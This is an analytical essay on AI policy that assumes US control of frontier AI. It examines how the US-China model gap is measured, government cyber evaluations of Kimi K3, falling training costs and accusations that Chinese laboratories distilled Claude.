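# AI policy that assumes one country controls the frontier, and what happens when rivals catch up

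## The assumption that one country controls frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In the early 2020s, almost all of these models came from a few companies in the United States, and American policy took shape around that fact. Officials restricted exports of advanced chips so that Chinese laboratories would fall behind, and lawmakers wrote safety rules for the developers within their jurisdiction. Both kinds of measure rest on the assumption, seldom stated, that the most capable AI will come from one country or will reach rival countries only after a long delay.

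In its simplest form, the assumption is no longer true. The United States and China now both build models at or near the frontier, with the United States ahead and every other country behind them both. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly sold American models. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing the frontier.

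### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier AI model is a network of simple processing units. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and training adjusts them until the network does well on a huge body of examples. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using selected examples and rewards for good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists the ingredients as data, specialised labour and computing power, and puts the cost of acquiring them for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

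People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Algorithms are the remaining ingredient, and better ones multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a hypothetical example. A $10 million training run might produce a model that solves 40 per cent of important coding tasks, and a $100 million run one that solves 60 per cent. An idea that doubles efficiency would then cut the cost of the 40 per cent model to $5 million. Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate,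 any fixed level of ability costs a sixteenth as much after two years.

As the cost of reaching a given capability falls, companies spend the savings on better models, so the frontier keeps moving and a laboratory short of chips may never reach it. That laboratory can still match the frontier of a year or two earlier for a fraction of what the first companies paid. A shortage of compute can therefore keep a rival out of first place for a long time, but it is much less effective at permanently denying the rival any particular capability.

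Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, plenty of data and cheap energy, but that none of these matter without enough compute. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, rates these advantages lower in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and that both countries pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian and Anthropic agree that chips are the tightest constraint. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, identifies money as another constraint. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Export controls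 therefore explain only part of China's compute shortage, and lifting them would not end it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, so it can watch for misuse and cut off customers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Most of the top American models are closed. Many Chinese companies have published their weights, which Chan sees as a way to win users around the world. Publication is irreversible, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines where nobody is monitoring.

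Chinese practice on releasing model weights may be changing. In July, MacCarthy (2026) reported in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. However, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro still came out in November.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei called the availability of a model's weights mostly a red herring, because what matters is how powerful the model is. That seems right about who holds the frontier but wrong about whose rules apply, since a regulator can deal with the company that runs a closed model but has no such company to deal with once someone has downloaded the weights.

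### Three claims inside the assumption

The single-leader assumption has a strong form, in which one country alone controls frontier AI, and a weak form, in which rivals follow but are far enough behind that the leader's own rules govern the risk. The assumption contains three claims that can fail separately.

One assumption is that the lead will last. The lead is the number of months by which one country's best models precede another country's equally capable models. A safety programme that takes two years to produce results needs the country to still be ahead in two years.

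Another assumption is that the leader controls an input that rivals cannot replace, which in practice means advanced chips and the machines that make them. If rivals can make, smuggle or rent a substitute, or can get the same result with less, the leader cannot protect its head start.

The last claim is that rules binding the leading country's companies cover most of the danger. It is easy to overlook because it concerns harm rather than who is ahead, but such rules can miss much of the danger even if the lead is permanent. If American law required every American developer to test its models for help with biological weapons, and a Chinese laboratory always stayed exactly three months behind, then three months after each American model passed its tests, there would be an equally capable model that never had to take them. If the laboratory published that model's weights, no later law could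 recall them.

The main policy instruments depend on these claims in different proportions.

| Instrument | Purpose | Claim it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Keep rivals short of compute | The leader controls an input that rivals cannot replace |
| Export controls on models and limits on foreign users | Stop rivals from using or copying the best systems | The lead lasts: a rival with an equal model of its own loses little |
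| Domestic safety laws | Make developers test and secure their models | Rules binding the leader's companies cover most of the danger |
| Pacing (deliberately slowing AI development) | Let safety work keep up | The lead lasts, and exceeds the length of the slowdown |
| Defences prepared during a lead | Repair weaknesses before rivals gain the same capability | The lead lasts until the repairs are done, though it need not last longer |

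### How the assumption entered policy

In September 2022 there was good reason to make the assumption. American and allied companies made the advanced chips, and by Chan's figures, the American chip designer Nvidia held 90 per cent or more of China's AI chip market before 2023. Amodei told ChinaTalk that before DeepSeek's rise, three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and no Chinese company could. Researchers had also found that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more compute. Together, these facts suggested that whoever controlled the chips could decide who built the best AI.

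In September 2022, Jake Sullivan announced a change of doctrine in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The United States had previously worked on a "sliding scale", in which staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was enough. Now it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Sullivan mentioned AI elsewhere in the speech but set no target for AI models, although people have since used the phrase more broadly than he did. The Biden administration's first broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China followed on 7 October.

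"One country" was always a simplification, because American control of compute, the crucial input, depended on allied governments with commercial interests of their own. Anthropic's own list of the companies behind the compute lead includes TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. In early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands were still refusing to stop their firms from servicing chipmaking machines already installed in Chinese factories, according to *Silent Saboteurs*, the research firm Rhodium Group's review of the assumptions in American AI policy.

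Confidence that the United States controlled frontier AI peaked in January 2025. On January 13, the Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Framework, which would have sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips and restricted exports of the weights of closed frontier models. Rhodium Group read it as an attempt to keep frontier training in the United States and trusted partner countries, and to tie other countries to American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. A week later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model comparable to o1, the model OpenAI had used to introduce step-by-step reasoning four months earlier.

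Amodei wrote his essay in response to the alarm that followed, and it contains the clearest statement of the strong form. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have those chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries holding such systems, and China might gain the upper hand by directing more of its talent and capital to military uses. If China did not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such systems. Since AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become a durable one.

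This argument depends on chips. Amodei expected some smuggling but did not think it fatal, because he thought a country could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $100 billion. On that reasoning, DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips did not prove that the controls had failed. He also told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, which he considered almost irrelevant because the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest. This claim is narrower than one of permanent supremacy, and also more fragile, because it requires the lead to hold in exactly the years when the most powerful systems arrive.

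In the same interview he explained that a two-year lead might let the United States spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. Western companies can all come under one law, so a careful company need not fear that a domestic competitor will skip the precautions, but he saw no such mechanism between the United States and China. His argument therefore relies on the lead to make up for American law not applying abroad.

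By May 2026 Anthropic had made American control of the frontier a policy goal. Its *2028* paper says American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that prompt action could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the favourable scenario, Chinese laboratories do not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the norms for AI. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. Anthropic expects a close race to weaken safety work in both countries, because companies would rush their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate.

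In Anthropic's account, the two scenarios differ in whether Washington closes two channels. The first is access to American compute, which Chinese laboratories get by smuggling chips or using data centres in other countries. The second is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan accepts that both help Chinese laboratories but doubts that they explain enough of China's progress. He told the committee that distillation improves a model only up to a point and that Chinese researchers have published real innovations. He expects export controls to slow China in the near term but not to stop it. If he is right, closing the channels would delay Chinese laboratories less than Anthropic hopes. The three-month gap that Raschka measured in December, which covers only publicly released models, looks more like the scenario Anthropic wanted to avoid.

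The Trump administration has wanted a lead for other reasons. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the world's standards. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, Nora Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Amodei and Sacks both assume that America must stay ahead, but they draw opposite conclusions about regulation, because Amodei thinks the lead gives America time to be cautious and Sacks thinks it is too small to give up any of it.

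Both positions also serve commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed frontier models, and the measures it recommends would hamper its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues more broadly that technology companies have used the fear of China since at least 2018 to resist regulation and win government contracts, and that they may have misread China's priorities. Chan's testimony partly supports that last point. He said Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI first than about spreading useful AI through factories, hospitals and public services. This weakens the idea that the two countries are racing toward the same goal, but it doesn't show that the lead is unimportant, since a model built for factories can still be misused.

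Qian believes that the American lead is real and that Washington's fear of losing it is overdone. On a visit to the capital, Qian kept hearing that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down, and asked how far would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, but the implicit one seemed to be the larger the better, much as Sullivan had put it for chips in 2022. A government with that goal has no point at which it can decide that its lead is large enough to start slowing down.

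## How far behind rivals are, and how the gap is measured

In 2026, estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones ranged from about two months to about nine. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because people measure different things.

### Points and months

A score gap is the difference between the scores of two countries' best models on the same test on the same day. The rival's lag, which is also the leader's lead, is the number of months since one of the leader's models first scored at least as high on that test as the rival's best model does today.

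The company Artificial Analysis runs many AI models through the same set of tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. In late November 2026, the top American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The gap in scores was 18 points, but the lag in time depends on when an American model first reached 47. Claude Fable 5.1 has 50 points on the current index, according to Artificial Analysis' results page *Claude Fable 5.1*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for it on 1 September. So the lag in late November was nearly three months, or longer if some American model from the summer would also score at least 47 on the current tests.

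Raschka used a different scale from the same company, the Progress Index, and also arrived at Fable 5.1. On that scale Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The same calculation gave 64 days on 4 November, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights. The lag rose because it grows by one day every day until the rival releases a better model, and then it drops.

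A new American model can widen the score gap without changing the lag. Fable 5.2 raised the top American score from 58 to 65 within about a month, but the lag stayed the same because American models had already passed Kimi's level.

Score gaps can also shrink while the lag stays the same, because most tests have a ceiling. Suppose the leader scores 60, 80, 90, 95 and 97 per cent on a test at six-month intervals, and the rival repeats each score six months later. The gap falls from 20 points to 10, 5 and then 2, so someone who saw only the scores would think the rival had almost caught up. Testers call such a test saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index in September for that reason.

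When the frontier speeds up, a rival can fall further behind on scores while staying the same number of months behind. If the leader improves at a steady rate, the score gap equals that rate multiplied by the lag. When the leader gains two points a month, a rival four months behind trails by eight points. If the leader speeds up to five points a month and the rival stays four months behind, the gap grows to 20 points. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) had this in mind in July when he wrote in *On Kimi K3* that China was fewer months behind than before, but that the months were "denser now".

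The more useful measure depends on what a government is worried about. A government that wants to repair weak software before rivals have the same hacking tools needs to know the lag. The score gap should matter more to one that expects to face a rival's systems this year, because each side would be using whatever systems it had at the time.

### The estimates for 2026

Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, has the broadest comparison of the two countries. It put the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one. Converting this gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast American models were improving on the same test.

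Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points.

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, measured the gap by task length instead of test scores. The research organisation METR rates a model by the longest task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla estimated 8 to 12 hours for the best closed models and found that open models reached that level about 4.4 months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models,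 and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, though Epoch AI's estimate of the gap is nearly the same.

Estimates of the lag are longer for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts it at four to seven months. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated company networks to break into, then identified the closed model that each open model matched. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like a Claude model from February on the short tasks and like one from the previous November on the networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

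| Source | Date | Method | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2026 | Difference in scores | Best US and Chinese models | 2.7 percentage points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average lag on a combined index | Open and closed models | 4 months (8 points) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Release dates of models with matching results | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
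| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Trend in task length | Open and closed models | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Lag on a combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Projection | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Lag on a combined index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

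Unlike the other figures, the nine-month figure is a conditional forecast. Tom's Hardware started from Mozilla's September range of three to six months and estimated that the gap would grow to nine months if American companies' defences against distillation slowed Chinese developers further.

Most measured estimates compare open models with closed ones and ignore nationality. In 2026 that was a fair substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the best open models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. It fails when a Chinese company keeps a model's weights private, as Alibaba did with Qwen 4, or sells access to a model before publishing the weights. Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi K3.1 Pro by 28 October, a week before its weights came out. Raschka's lag of 64 days, measured to the release of the weights, would have been 57 days or less if measured to the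 model's first use.

The measured gap also depends on which open model is used. When Epoch AI published its cyber estimate in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were still unpublished, so GLM-5.3 represented the open models. At the end of that month, GLM-5.3 had 32 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. Kimi's higher general score does not prove that it is better at hacking, but Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months and Raschka's of three are based on different models as well as different skills.

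Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in models' training data, and developers can tune a model to its style of question. *How far behind are open models?* checks for this effect by comparing results on nine public tests and eight private ones. It puts open models four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

Artificial Analysis ran into the same problem on 28 October, when it replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5, which for the first time gave 60 per cent of the weight to private tests or hidden answers. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, a week before it became so. The models themselves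 had not changed, and IT之家 interpreted the new version as correcting scores that developers had inflated on public questions.

That is probably part of the explanation. But version 5 also gave more weight to long practical tasks, which take many steps and the use of tools, and Chinese models may be weaker at those. Kimi also scored only 37 per cent, against 68 for Claude Opus 5.5, on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard exam questions that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does not mark as private. Leaked questions would have raised Kimi's score on that test, so they cannot explain the deficit. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi scored 67 per cent, the highest of any model. An average over tests like these depends heavily on the weights, and different but equally sensible weights would give a different gap.

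### The government tests of Kimi K3

The most careful public test of a single Chinese model assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter predecessor of K3.1 Pro. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly published the results a week after Moonshot AI opened access to the model on 16 July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking through it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20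 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts at it, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 24 per cent. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it came out. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 on average. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models that the institutes had tested earlier completed it six and seven times.

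In the same month, Kimi K3 looked almost level with the frontier on general tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports Artificial Analysis scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5, then the leader, and 57 for Kimi K3. A model can evidently be four points behind on a broad index and still fail completely at the hardest stage of a dangerous skill. The broad index would have badly misled policymakers concerned with cyberattacks.

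The institutes called their results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model, they could run only some of their usual tests, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than for the other models. The simulated network has no defenders, sets off no alarms and contains a route its builders put there deliberately. The assessment also doesn't estimate the lag in months. Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3's abilities as a whole lag by at least four months and most likely six, but warned that the published scores came from running the model at maximum effort.

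The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most that each model could do, but ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and an American model, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the gap in scores. On some tasks the weaker model, Kimi K3, may be more useful.

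Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey drew on these results in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper about countries that have no frontier developer of their own. They conclude that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks is real but narrowing. The gap is well established, but the assessment is weaker evidence that it is narrowing, because it shows Kimi K3 beating an older open model, and closed models had been improving too. In April 2026 AISI had seen some of the largest jumps since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its finding of a narrower lag did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, and Kimi K3's results suggest that by July they had not.

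### What the measures leave out

All of these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company holds back a finished model for three months of safety testing while its Chinese competitor releases at once, the public lag is three months shorter than the real one. If the Chinese company waits instead, the public lag is three months longer. A country that became more careful about releases would therefore appear to be losing its lead, even if its laboratories were as far ahead as before.

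Reporting that a model "can" do something also doesn't show how reliably it does it. Kimi K3 and the best closed models have all completed "The Last Ones", but anyone who needs the attack to work on a particular night would still much prefer a closed model. Kimi K3's single success is weak evidence of its reliability, since its true success rate could be 1 per cent or 40 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent, ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for much of a model's unreliability if failures cost little and alert nobody, though in a real company network they might well alert somebody.

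AISI found that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was weaker, but its user could make about 70 attempts for the price of one Claude run. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

An index score measures a model already running on suitable machines, so it doesn't reflect how much hardware the model needs. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it calls for 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 40. A small group with one server is therefore much further behind than the four-month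 estimate implies. A state is not limited to one server, but its usable capability also depends on how many copies of a model it can run at once. A country with an equal model and a tenth of the chips could run far fewer AI agents, and none of the estimates in the table would reflect this difference.

### From DeepSeek R1 to the end of 2026

Rivals had started catching up before R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four tests for each period and found that DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 followed in January 2025 and caused far more alarm, although by Raschka's method it was 130 days behind at release.

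In Raschka's later figures for Chinese releases, the lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3, whose weights appeared in the summer of 2026, to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These figures measure the lag on release day, when it is lowest, and three flagship models are few data points for a trend. Epoch AI's average lag, by contrast, rose from three months in October 2025 to four in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of R1.

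In cybersecurity, the lag narrowed for a while. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months in October 2026 might mean that the gap had widened again, or only that Epoch AI uses different tests. The score gap on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 3 points in early September to 18 in late November, partly because of a new version of the index and partly because of stronger American models. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 went from 95 days behind in the summer to more than six months by early November. After K3.1 Pro's weights were released, the best downloadable Chinese model was 64 days behind.

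By Raschka's method, the gap fluctuated between roughly two months and more than six rather than closing steadily, shrinking with each large Chinese release and growing in between. Kimi K3 revived talk of China drawing level, but Mowshowitz pointed out that a preliminary, unofficial score for the model on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the trend line set by earlier Chinese releases.

Projections differ on whether the gap will close or widen. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, by late summer 2027. But the lags recorded since R1 do not appear to be approaching zero, and small errors in the two estimated growth rates can move that date by years. The projection that the gap will widen to nine months has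 a clearer mechanism, since Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it could not rent enough chips, but it also assumes that distillation matters as much as American companies say it does.

A law that assumes a single leader and takes two years to pass and enforce would come too late whether rivals are three months behind or seven. The difference matters more for fixing a known set of software flaws, where a few months can be enough and four more could decide whether the work is finished in time. Even the longest measured lag, the ten months at the top of the ranges for private tests and for cybersecurity in 2025, is shorter than the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes the United States can lock in.

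## How capability spreads from the leading country to others

Chinese developers have fewer chips and smaller budgets than their American competitors, yet in 2026 their best models were usually only months behind. One reason is that a given capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Falling costs alone would probably leave them further behind than they are, but they also have good engineers, train on the outputs of American models, and can use research and weights that anyone can download.

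### Falling training costs

Training a program to classify photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to two trends whose effects multiply. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same result. In their notation, an investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), which yields performance p = f_a(b). Both functions rise over time, so performance improves even if investment stays the same.

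A given level of AI performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). The same budget also buys a better model each year, so the richest developer's models improve too (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of training a model to a given level of capability by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each training run, a follower spends $100 million, and today only the $1 billion run produces a model with a certain hacking skill. After about 22 months, the follower's $100 million run produces that skill too. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. A group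 with $10 million has to wait another 22 months for the hacking skill.

If budgets stay constant, the lag depends only on their ratio and on how fast efficiency improves. Raschka measured a lag of three months in December 2026. At the rates above, a follower would have to spend almost three-quarters as much as the leader to stay that close. Chan's investment figures for Alibaba and Microsoft imply a yearly ratio of about 4.5 to one, which would mean a lag of 14 months. This check is crude, because those sums pay for much besides training and the efficiency estimates are old, but it suggests that falling costs are only part of the explanation.

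Most of the model's simplifications should make it underestimate the lag. It assumes constant budgets, although leaders have raised theirs fastest. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. It also assumes that everyone shares the same efficiency gains, although the leading companies now keep their best algorithms secret. But the model also assumes that developers use only what they have trained themselves, and a follower that can learn from the leader's models can catch up faster than that.

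Leaders also lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing and latecomers catch up. Some dangerous skills may be similar. A model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere, unless somebody has used the better one to secure the network.

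No government can stop training costs from falling without stopping research. A government can make a rival's chips scarcer or worse, and laboratories can slow the spread of algorithmic improvements by keeping them secret. Neither measure stops the rival's own researchers from improving their algorithms.

### Engineering with fewer chips

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American export rules, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its network contains many separate blocks, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each word fragment, so V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at once. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, a figure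 that leaves out earlier research and experiments.

To make R1, DeepSeek gave V3 math and programming problems with answers a computer could check, and rewarded reasoning that led to correct answers. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei credited the company with real innovations in efficiency but considered V3 roughly in line with the trend of falling costs.

Moonshot AI took the sparse design further. According to its *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 is about four times the size of V3 and activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time. K3 also uses Kimi Delta Attention, which reduces the memory and computation that long texts require, and Attention Residuals, which lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally. Late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up the low-level programs that run on the chips.

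Moonshot estimates that these changes, with better data and training methods, let K3 turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier, in July 2025. Amodei guessed that the whole industry was becoming about four times as efficient each year. If the two figures measure the same thing, Moonshot's efficiency improved no faster than the industry's, and its architecture alone cannot explain how it made up for a shortage of chips.

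The release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot, a company with roughly 300 employees, still surprised people who study the industry. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had said Chinese laboratories had too little compute to truly reach the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. After the release, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said Moonshot's small, talented team had made up for much of the shortage, and pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

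A sparse model reduces computation, but it still needs enough memory to hold all its weights. K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, only slightly less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind observed that a small laboratory may be able to make a frontier model that it cannot afford to serve.

A follower with good engineering still needs chips for training. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. The person said the capacity available inside China could not make up the shortfall (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters, in The Business Times).

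Scarcity may also have changed what Chinese researchers work on. Jin and colleagues counted papers on compression, cheaper training and similar subjects, and found that Chinese output grew relative to American output after the export controls of October 2022. However, China's total output of AI research was growing quickly anyway, so some of the increase in the number of papers would have appeared even if researchers had not changed their focus.

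### Distillation and the dispute over it

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large set of questions or tasks, stores its answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. People call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student gets worked examples that human experts would charge a great deal to write. Examples that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful for training than answers alone, so Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning rather than show it in full. A teacher can also write new problems for the student, or grade its attempts so that it learns by trial and error as well as by imitation.

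Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, in which companies that it does not allow to use Claude run large, covert campaigns to distil it, usually through fake accounts.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the success of R1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reported. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic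 reported much larger figures in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
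| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, and not every exchange was used to train a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and saved at least some of those answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The totals are good evidence of heavy use, but they don't reliably show how much any Chinese model improved.

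American officials have gone further than Anthropic. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best public model, to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Anthropic's September report doesn't support that detail. The only distillation case it mentions involving Fable is an attempt that Z.ai abandoned. The Moonshot requests it traces went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different series of Claude models. Kratsios may have had other intelligence, but he published none with the accusation.

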